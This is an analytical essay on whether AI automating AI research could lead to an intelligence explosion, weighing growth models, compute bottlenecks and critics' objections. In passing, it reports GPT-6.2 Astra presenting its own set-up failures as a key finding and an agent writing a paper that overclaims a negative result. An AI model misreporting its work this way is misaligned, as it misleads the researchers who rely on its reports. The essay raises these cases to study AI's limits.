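Redwood Research attributes two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs, so software has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, this requires a 5.3-fold uplift in labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Redwood says the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies an uplift of about 8, while Kwa guesses 3.5.

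The required uplift depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has measured well. Redwood Research also finds exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would require uplifts of 21 and 3.7 respectively. The average answer in Anthropic's Slack poll, about 12, is consistent with a doubled pace, but so is almost any answer between 4 and 20.

### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Cotra's calculation takes the uplift as given. In a loop, better software also increases the uplift, which produces better software. Economists who study innovation have a standard formula for this kind of process. With compute included, it is

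$g = c \, A^{-\beta} \, (L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha})^{\lambda}$

Here $A$ is the level of software, which doubles when the same capability takes half the compute. Its growth rate is $g$, and $c$ is a constant. The other three letters describe how research works:

- $\beta$ is how fast ideas get harder to find. At 0.7, each doubling of $A$ cuts the growth rate from the same effort by 38%. At 0.4, it cuts it by 24%.
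- $\alpha$ is the weight of labour relative to compute. At 0.5 they matter equally.
- $\lambda$ is the return to doing more research at once. At 1, doubling both labour and compute doubles the growth rate. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. Keep $K$ fixed, so that the company adds no chips. The formula becomes

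$g \propto A^{\alpha\lambda - \beta}$

Growth speeds up if $\alpha\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that the extra labour from each software gain speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. If $\alpha\lambda$ is smaller than $\beta$, growth slows down.

The table gives the months needed for each doubling of software when $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

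| Doubling | β = 0.4 | Constant rate (β = 0.5) | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Second | 11.2 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Third | 10.4 | 12 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 9.7 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 9.1 | 12 | 20.9 |
| Total | 52 | 60 | 81 |

With $\beta$ at 0.4, the loop is self-sustaining, so each doubling comes sooner than the last even though nobody adds people or chips. But after more than four years, progress is only about eight months ahead of where steady growth would have taken it. The pace of progress takes ten doublings, or about seven and a half years, to double. In this model, the range of conditions that keeps self-improvement at a pace people could follow is not especially narrow, though Yudkowsky thought it would be extremely narrow.

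If the formula held forever, the doubling times would shrink so fast that software would become infinitely good after about fifteen years. Genewein and colleagues call such growth hyperbolic. Growth in any real system eventually flattens, so the formula is useful only for the early doublings.

Progress can also be fast in a loop that fades, because full automation might suddenly increase the amount of research labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large this increase could be. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. An AI uses around 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, which implies a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. Even a tenth of that would far exceed the thousands of researchers the leading companies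 employ.

Suppose the jump is only tenfold. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the pace immediately rises by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Even with $\beta$ at 0.7, the first five doublings take about 25 months, half as long as in the self-sustaining loop without a jump. The pace stays above its starting level until after the eighth doubling. A company could therefore have several years of unusually fast progress without meeting the condition for a self-sustaining loop.

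### How quickly do ideas run out?

In many fields, from computer hardware to agriculture, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. This is probably true of AI too, so the dispute is about how strong the effect is.

Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their main calculation. The condition is then that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, which they write as

$r = \lambda / \beta > 1$

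They take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of $r$ for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. At that point, what would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks.

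This loop is much faster than the one in the table, but the estimates of $r$ are uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes a loop that fades. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, so the result depends on where one draws the boundary of a subfield.

The data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have needed the extra chips, in which case the true $r$ is lower. But most estimates of $r$ omit improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model, so they could be too low. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, which undervalues gains in capability if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can.

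The average $\lambda$ of 1.40 is surprising because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives a reason to expect that doubling researchers would less than double the speed of progress. Two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge, whereas two identical factories make twice as many goods as one. To get full value from a million copies of an AI researcher, a company would have to find a million different useful tasks for them to do at the same time.

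If $\lambda$ were 1 and $r$ stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months rather than 17. So crowding among researchers would delay an explosion but not prevent one, unless it also lowered $r$.

Compute could make a bigger difference. If it matters as much as labour, $r$ has to exceed 2 rather than 1, and none of the three central estimates does. This adjustment may be too harsh. Chan and colleagues mean $r$ to describe what extra labour achieves with compute held constant, and if the estimates measured that, they would already include the adjustment. But they come from a period when labour and compute grew together, so nobody knows how much of it they include.

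### Measuring the loop with people still in it

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the loop is now, before full automation. They ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI alone keeps speeding up progress while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

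strength = return to research × rise in research effort from better AI × rise in capability from better software

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If their product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. At that return, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of software efficiency also roughly doubles research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so moving Anthropic's researchers from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make research about 15% more productive to sustain the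 loop.

The recent average looks lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimated in the company's survey, each point was worth

$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$

The loop's strength would then be about 0.6. Even that may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and because labour is only one input to research. If compute matters as much as labour, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, and each point is worth about 4%.

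But an average over sixteen points can hide a steep rise. If each of the first eight points had added 4% and each of the last eight 14%, the total would still be close to fourfold, and the loop would now be almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the returns are rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The threshold is also uncertain. It is based on software efficiency tripling each year, but Ho's best guess is a tenfold yearly gain across the whole process of building a model. With his figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% average is already above it. However, research inputs may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster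 growth in inputs would mean that each unit of research has produced less progress, which would raise the threshold again.

The calibration therefore doesn't settle whether the loop is self-sustaining, but it shows which numbers would. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026). They say the least certain link is how much a more capable model speeds up software progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

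Even a loop that passes the threshold might do so only for a while, because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that step's cost to zero would double overall efficiency, but progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

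One experiment looks like a small spurt. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train quickly. Each 1% speed-up from human contributors costs roughly $2,500. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than people would have, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run on a problem that people had already worked on, so later models may do better. Still, it suggests that, at that point, using more AI labour was a poor substitute for making the AI more capable.

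The condition also covers only the abilities that help with AI R&D. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" capabilities, and they call the ones that matter for the wider economy "broad." The terms here describe capabilities, not kinds of self-improvement. Faster progress in narrow capabilities does not necessarily carry over to broad ones.

### Does scarce compute cap the speed-up?

With the product $L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$, extra labour always helps, though less than proportionally. Critics of the intelligence explosion are often more pessimistic. They think labour and compute are complements, like drivers and lorries, so past a certain point another million AI researchers would add nothing without more chips. If labour and compute are instead good substitutes, researchers can replace many experiments with more careful thought about which ones to run.

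In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the condition for a software-only explosion in each case. The table gives their results in the notation above and applies them to the two worked examples, with compute fixed.

| Labour and compute are | Condition | β = 0.4 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes | λ > β | Speeds up | Speeds up |
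| In between (the product formula) | αλ > β | Speeds up | Slows down |
| Complements | β < 0 | Slows down | Slows down |

If research compute and cognitive labor are complements, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to test whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. They estimated it at 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good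 substitutes.

They then repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments close to the size of a frontier model, because researchers may need these rather than compute as such. A company with ten times the compute whose models are also ten times as large can run no more of these experiments than before. Better software doesn't help either, because it raises the effective compute for experiments and for the final model equally. With this input, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

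So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions, depending on how one defines an experiment. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If that ratio changed over the years, the second result in particular could be badly wrong.

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a trial at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand trials with the compute needed for one full-size trial. But as long as that ratio stays fixed, the gain happens only once, and the bottleneck returns as models grow. To avoid this, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, since researchers already extrapolate some trends from very small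 runs. Predicting whether a particular new idea will work at scale is harder.

A related worry is that some software gains exist only at scale, as suggested by the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until the company built a larger cluster. Cunningham and colleagues answer that researchers may have found methods of this kind because they were scaling up. A company with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look mainly for methods that work well in small runs. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it at a frontier company.

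Redwood Research leans towards the product formula, at least when labour or compute rises by less than a factor of 30. For larger increases, it thinks labour and compute might behave much more like complements. This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence, and it fits the recent doubling at Anthropic.

In practice, a company doesn't have to hold its compute fixed, and Tadepalli argued that it has a strong reason to buy more chips when its researchers have more ideas to test. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). If compute rises in step with software in the example where $\beta$ is 0.7, the condition becomes $\lambda > \beta$, so the loop speeds up instead of fading, and five doublings take about 41 months rather than 81.

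That would require 32 times the compute in less than three and a half years. Anthropic's spending would have to rise from its present $40 billion a year to about $1.3 trillion a year at today's prices. If a dollar keeps buying 1.5 times as much compute each year, the trend that Genewein and colleagues report, the figure would be closer to $320 billion. AI revenue would have to cover that cost, or investors would have to be convinced that it soon will.

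This creates a second loop, in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue buys chips, and the chips are used to make better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with the research loop and finds that growth becomes explosive if the two together are stronger than diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The bottleneck argument is therefore weaker against an explosion that includes chip factories and power stations than against one from software alone, though the broader kind would take longer and be easier to see coming.

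### The recursive reproduction number

During an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

$\mathcal{R} = \dfrac{\chi a}{\sigma}$

Here $a$ is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that increase that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If the expression is above 1, each small gain leads to larger ones in later rounds of development, and if it is below 1, the effects of each gain die away.

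In the simple model, $\mathcal{R}$ is $\alpha\lambda/\beta$ if nothing is lost on the way. It is 1.25 when $\beta$ is 0.4 and about 0.7 when $\beta$ is 0.7. Burtsev's version adds the losses, which can determine whether the loop sustains itself. If 30% of the gain in the self-sustaining example never reached the next model, because people couldn't review the agents' work fast enough or the work failed at full scale, $\mathcal{R}$ would fall from 1.25 to below 0.9. Having people in the process doesn't necessarily lower $\mathcal{R}$, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently.

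In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or chips can speed up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}$. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, and when $\mathcal{R}$ has just passed 1, progress may look like ordinary growth for some time. To tell whether $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, researchers would have to measure over several generations how much each AI model adds to research and how much harder the next gain is.

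This matters for the forecasts that followed METR's assessment. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario many people had considered too fast. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They roughly define this as an AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

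The forecasters have good reason to bring their dates forward, because a company that already has a large speed-up is closer to full automation. But a measured doubling is little evidence about the value of $\mathcal{R}$, and going from an automated researcher to superintelligence within months requires either an $\mathcal{R}$ well above 1 or a very large initial jump in labour.

The time it takes to build a new model also limits the speed of the loop. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, and preparation and testing add to that. Suppose a full cycle takes six months and $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.25. However much research the AI does between models, an extra gain grows by at most a quarter per cycle, so it needs at least about 19 months to double. Companies can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch, but Chan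 and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

$\mathcal{R}$ also changes as AI improves. Burtsev models a research approach in which progress gets harder as it nears a limit. In one version, $\sigma$ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 at four fifths of the way. If $\chi a$ stays at 5, $\mathcal{R}$ starts at 2.5 and drops below 1 at three fifths of the way. The loop would amplify strongly and then die down, unless someone found a new approach with a more distant limit.

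Finally, companies learn from each other through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Imagine two companies that each have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.7 from their own work, plus 0.4 from the other's improvements. Each company's loop would fade in isolation, but the combined $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.1, so improvements amplify. A company that measured only how its models affect its own research would miss this. Secrecy weakens the connection between companies. Anthropic removed details from METR's assessment that might have helped other developers speed up, which may also have slightly weakened the industry-wide loop.

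## Objections to the step from automated AI research to superintelligence

The formulas for a self-sustaining loop describe how an AI that can already do all the research would make software more efficient. For today's models to lead to superintelligence, AI must first become able to do all of that research, and the more efficient software must then produce superhuman skill in nearly every other field. Many people doubt one or both steps.

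Researchers differ in how strongly they doubt that automated AI research will lead to superintelligence. In November 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. The main objections attack different premises of the argument for an intelligence explosion, so answering one may not answer the others.

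### Research judgement

The argument's first premise is that AI will match the best human AI designers. These designers stand out mainly for their research judgement, and critics doubt that current training methods can produce it in AI.

For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

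GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, whereas a careful researcher would first have suspected the set-up. The models acting as researchers could suggest promising directions, but they had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

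Results for newer models were similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a serious weakness for a research loop without people, because a system can't correct its own work if it can't recognise better work.

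These tests are limited evidence about AI R&D. Epoch's staff study AI but don't build frontier models. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered, so the tests overrepresent tasks that AI still does badly. For example, it dropped basic chart-making once Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Scores can also change quickly. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had scored weeks earlier, if the two rounds are comparable.

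Anthropic's main reply starts from its view that most progress in AI is incremental. It cites Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argues that AI is automating the perspiration. This argument supports the narrow version of recursive self-improvement better than the broad one, since people would still have to supply the inspiration.

Anthropic also suggests that judgement may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, like explaining why a joke is funny or solving linguistic riddles, which models once did badly. But other abilities have improved and then levelled off. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of writing quality. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he expects research ability to level off too, because there are too many possible directions to search and no single target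 to aim at.

Mathematical results from 2026 are better evidence for Anthropic's side. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. These results make it hard to maintain that present methods can only recombine what people already know.

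But having an idea for a proof is different from deciding what to prove, and mathematicians chose both problems long ago. Alpöge also guided the approach to the second. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, helped with the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. So a model that relies on its first attempt in Epoch's tests can greatly improve on a first attempt when a program confirms that each new version still works.

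If AI never acquires research judgement, the first premise is false and people remain a necessary part of the loop. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that it never will. In Anthropic's test of choosing next steps, newer models did better than older ones, and the proofs show inventiveness that few people expected so soon. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. For now, the objection is a reason to expect the broad loop to come later, perhaps only after a new training method.

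### Work that a computer can't check

Another objection to the first premise concerns why judgement might lag behind. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Most tests of AI research ability use tasks with checkable answers, so rising scores may be weak evidence of progress on open-ended ones.

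The way companies train models gives some reason to expect them to improve more at coding and mathematics than at choosing research questions. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of the recent progress in those two fields to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. Nobody knows how to write such a program to check whether a research question is worth a year of work.

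Kapoor and Narayanan also took part in an experiment on open-ended research, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, web access, additional computing power and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would any submission.

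They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering well, however. They repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although nine of eleven collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the ones the authors had started with.

The agents dropped those hypotheses when they failed tests on small, synthetic or hand-picked datasets, even though such failures proved little. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that what it had looked for didn't exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent.

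The agents also made poor use of criticism. A second AI, which saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. It pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over.

This detail could support a reply to the objection. If AI is better at judging research than at doing it, a company could use the AI's judgements as a training signal, which would make open-ended work checkable. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Someone would have to test whether AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones.

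The study covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The papers were so poor that bias probably didn't decide the outcome, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software had nearly all the same faults. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, because stronger ones have come out since. Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team couldn't test it properly.

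The best reply is that much of AI research has measurable goals, such as faster training, cheaper answers or higher scores. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, treats AI's progress in fields where results can be checked as a sign of what will happen to AI research. He thinks AIs will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined metrics.

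Lambert answers that improving a single metric is easy, but doing so without harming anything else is hard. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in achieving those gains without making the model worse elsewhere. He also gives the example of "AutoML", which searched automatically for better model designs. While he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, many people expected it to change the work of AI researchers, but it never changed his.

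Suppose a new training method raises a model's mathematics score by three points, lowers its writing score by one and makes training 10% more expensive. Computers can measure all three effects, but somebody has to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. A company could give each effect a weight and let AI maximise the total, but it would still need judgement to tell whether the weights were right.

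Even if this objection holds, AI can still improve whatever companies can measure, which may be most of what separates one model from the next. That would be enough for broad recursive self-improvement only if measurable gains eventually produce better judgement about things that nobody can measure. There is no strong evidence either way, since the models with the largest measurable gains are also the newest and the least studied.

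### Friction and Amdahl's law

Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI, but thinks the process loses something in each cycle, so he calls it "lossy self-improvement". He argues that recursive self-improvement can lead to an explosion only if the loop is closed, each model brings larger improvements than the last, and no friction builds up. He expects friction to prevent all three conditions from being met, so that progress will look in hindsight more like a straight line than an exponential curve. This disputes the third and fourth premises, that gains don't get harder to reach and that no outside limit binds first.

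Besides diminishing returns and the shortage of compute, friction comes from the parts of the work that AI hasn't sped up. Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers, describes the effect. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the whole becomes

$S = \dfrac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$

times as fast. Take a project that needs 100 days, and suppose AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other ten remain, so the project takes 10.9 days. The total gain is about ninefold, and even infinitely fast AI would only raise it to tenfold.

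| Share of the work AI speeds up | Total gain if that share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Speeding up 99% of the work tenfold brings the same gain as speeding up 90% of it a hundredfold. Therefore, once AI is fast, a company gains more by widening the range of work AI can do than by making AI faster.

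At Anthropic, for example, code review is a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

Supervision is also hard to speed up. Lambert writes that a researcher gains a lot by going from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents, but that few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day. If setting each task and checking the result took only ten minutes, 400 tasks would take 67 hours.

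AI could assign the tasks instead of people. Lambert expects this to help less than one might hope, because similar models tend to come up with similar solutions, however many copies a company runs. Salvaggio makes a related point with the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound loops and turns into noise because nothing new enters the system. He thinks a self-improving system would need varied inputs, which are harder to supply than tasks that a program can grade.

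The comparison with a microphone goes too far for AI research, because every experiment, even a failed training run, brings in information that the models didn't have. But the point about similar copies is sound, and it is another reason to think that a million AI researchers would achieve less than a million times as much as one.

The best reply to Lambert is that Amdahl's law treats the share of work left over as fixed, while in AI research that share has been shrinking. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% in the example lifts the total gain from ninefold to fiftyfold. Anthropic has already handed part of its code review to Claude, and suggests that organisations may get better at finding and removing bottlenecks. Epoch AI has rated each of its sixty-odd AI R&D tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings every few months could help check whether bottlenecks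 are being removed, because it would show whether the low ratings are rising or only the high ones.

If the low ratings stay low, the loop greatly speeds up a company's research, which then continues at a steady, faster pace. This is the best outcome of the narrow version. If the ratings rise until AI can do every task, Amdahl's law no longer limits the pace, which then depends on compute and on how fast ideas get harder to find. The remaining tasks are likely to be the ones that require judgement, so much of the dispute about friction repeats the dispute about judgement.

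The last source of friction Lambert identifies is political. Research leaders decide which projects get chips, and he doubts that a company would let AI spend billions of dollars' worth of compute on experiments without human involvement. He thinks this slows progress only slightly but reassures people who fear losing control of AI. This friction depends on companies' choices, though, and a company that believed its rivals were letting AI make more of these decisions would be tempted to do the same.

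Progress since then hasn't settled the question. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026, which doesn't look linear. But Lambert had also predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, and he notes that the bottom of every S-shaped curve feels like an exponential. In October, Lambert agreed in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that models would be superhuman engineers of large GPU systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

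Friction is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky described, but a weaker reason to doubt that superintelligence would arrive at all, because lossy self-improvement can still produce it if it continues.

### From AI research to everything else

The fifth premise is that an AI skilled at designing AI will also be skilled at all other intellectual work. Critics raise two doubts. An AI might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at politics, or it might be brilliant at both but still have to wait for factories, laboratories and parliaments. Only the first limitation would prevent superintelligence, because superintelligence is defined by intellectual ability.

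Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science, with robotics perhaps following quickly. Patel goes further and expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The year's results in mathematics partly support the idea of transfer, since the models that write code were also good at proofs. But proofs and code both have checkable answers, so these results only show transfer between similar tasks.

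Evidence from work that is harder to check is more mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on Epoch's own tasks. Hong and colleagues also gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked it to design a graphic. Its graphic was so crammed with information that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart. Models that get better at engineering don't seem to automatically develop better taste in charts.

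The deeper difficulty is that politics provides much less feedback than AI research. A computer can test a faster training routine thousands of times in a day, but a country holds a national election only every few years, and nobody can rerun one with a different campaign to see what would have changed. An AI that had mastered AI design could build a better learner, as Chalmers suggested, but that learner would still need a source of knowledge about politics.

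It might need much less of that knowledge than current models do. People become skilled politicians after a few dozen campaigns, so learning from little data is possible, and automated AI research might discover a method for it. Lambert is sceptical. He thinks AI will make the industry very good at making progress on known targets but may not bring the new paradigms, such as models that keep learning, that new kinds of ability would need. Transfer therefore depends on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict, and it is the least supported of the five premises.

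A separate objection is that slow processes in the outside world limit how much AI can speed up progress. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well find drug candidates faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Suppose a drug takes twelve years, with four to find it and eight to test and approve it. An AI that found it instantly would cut the total to eight years, so patients would get new drugs only one and a half times as fast.

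Narayanan and Kapoor had made the general case in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argued that new technologies are adopted far more slowly than they advance, especially where mistakes endanger people. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same distinction and suggests that many barriers in society would resist better AI more than people assume. Anthropic largely agrees, writing that no amount of intelligence can make an election happen earlier than a constitution allows.

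Barriers like these can change, though. Kapoor and colleagues treat them as the start of the analysis and ask, for instance, whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing. Some barriers exist because physical or biological processes take time, such as the years it takes for a side effect to appear. Others are rules and habits that people could change if AI gave them good reason to.

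These arguments refute the assumption that the world would change as fast as the AI, but not the broad claim as defined. An AI could surpass every living pharmacologist and still have to wait for a clinical trial. Erdil's forecasts reflect this difference. He gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a one-in-five chance, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

### The word "self"

Some critics object to the term "self-improvement" more than to the forecast. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Companies run many copies of a model, but people set the tasks and design the signals used to decide which results to keep. He argues that something has to produce these signals and change them when they stop being useful, and that no current model can do this equally well for every part of its own design.

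Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic described a useful coding tool operated by humans in June. He says this falls well short of AGI, which will require new ideas as well as better code. According to Tom's Hardware, he called Anthropic's account a "bait and switch" because the company promised a system that improves itself but delivered evidence of people coding faster.

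Marcus was right about the evidence, since Anthropic's figures on code and output cover only narrow recursive self-improvement. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic didn't break down how much recent progress came from the self-improvement loop and how much from compute, data and human researchers. METR later estimated AI's share of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind that estimate, so this criticism has been only partly answered.

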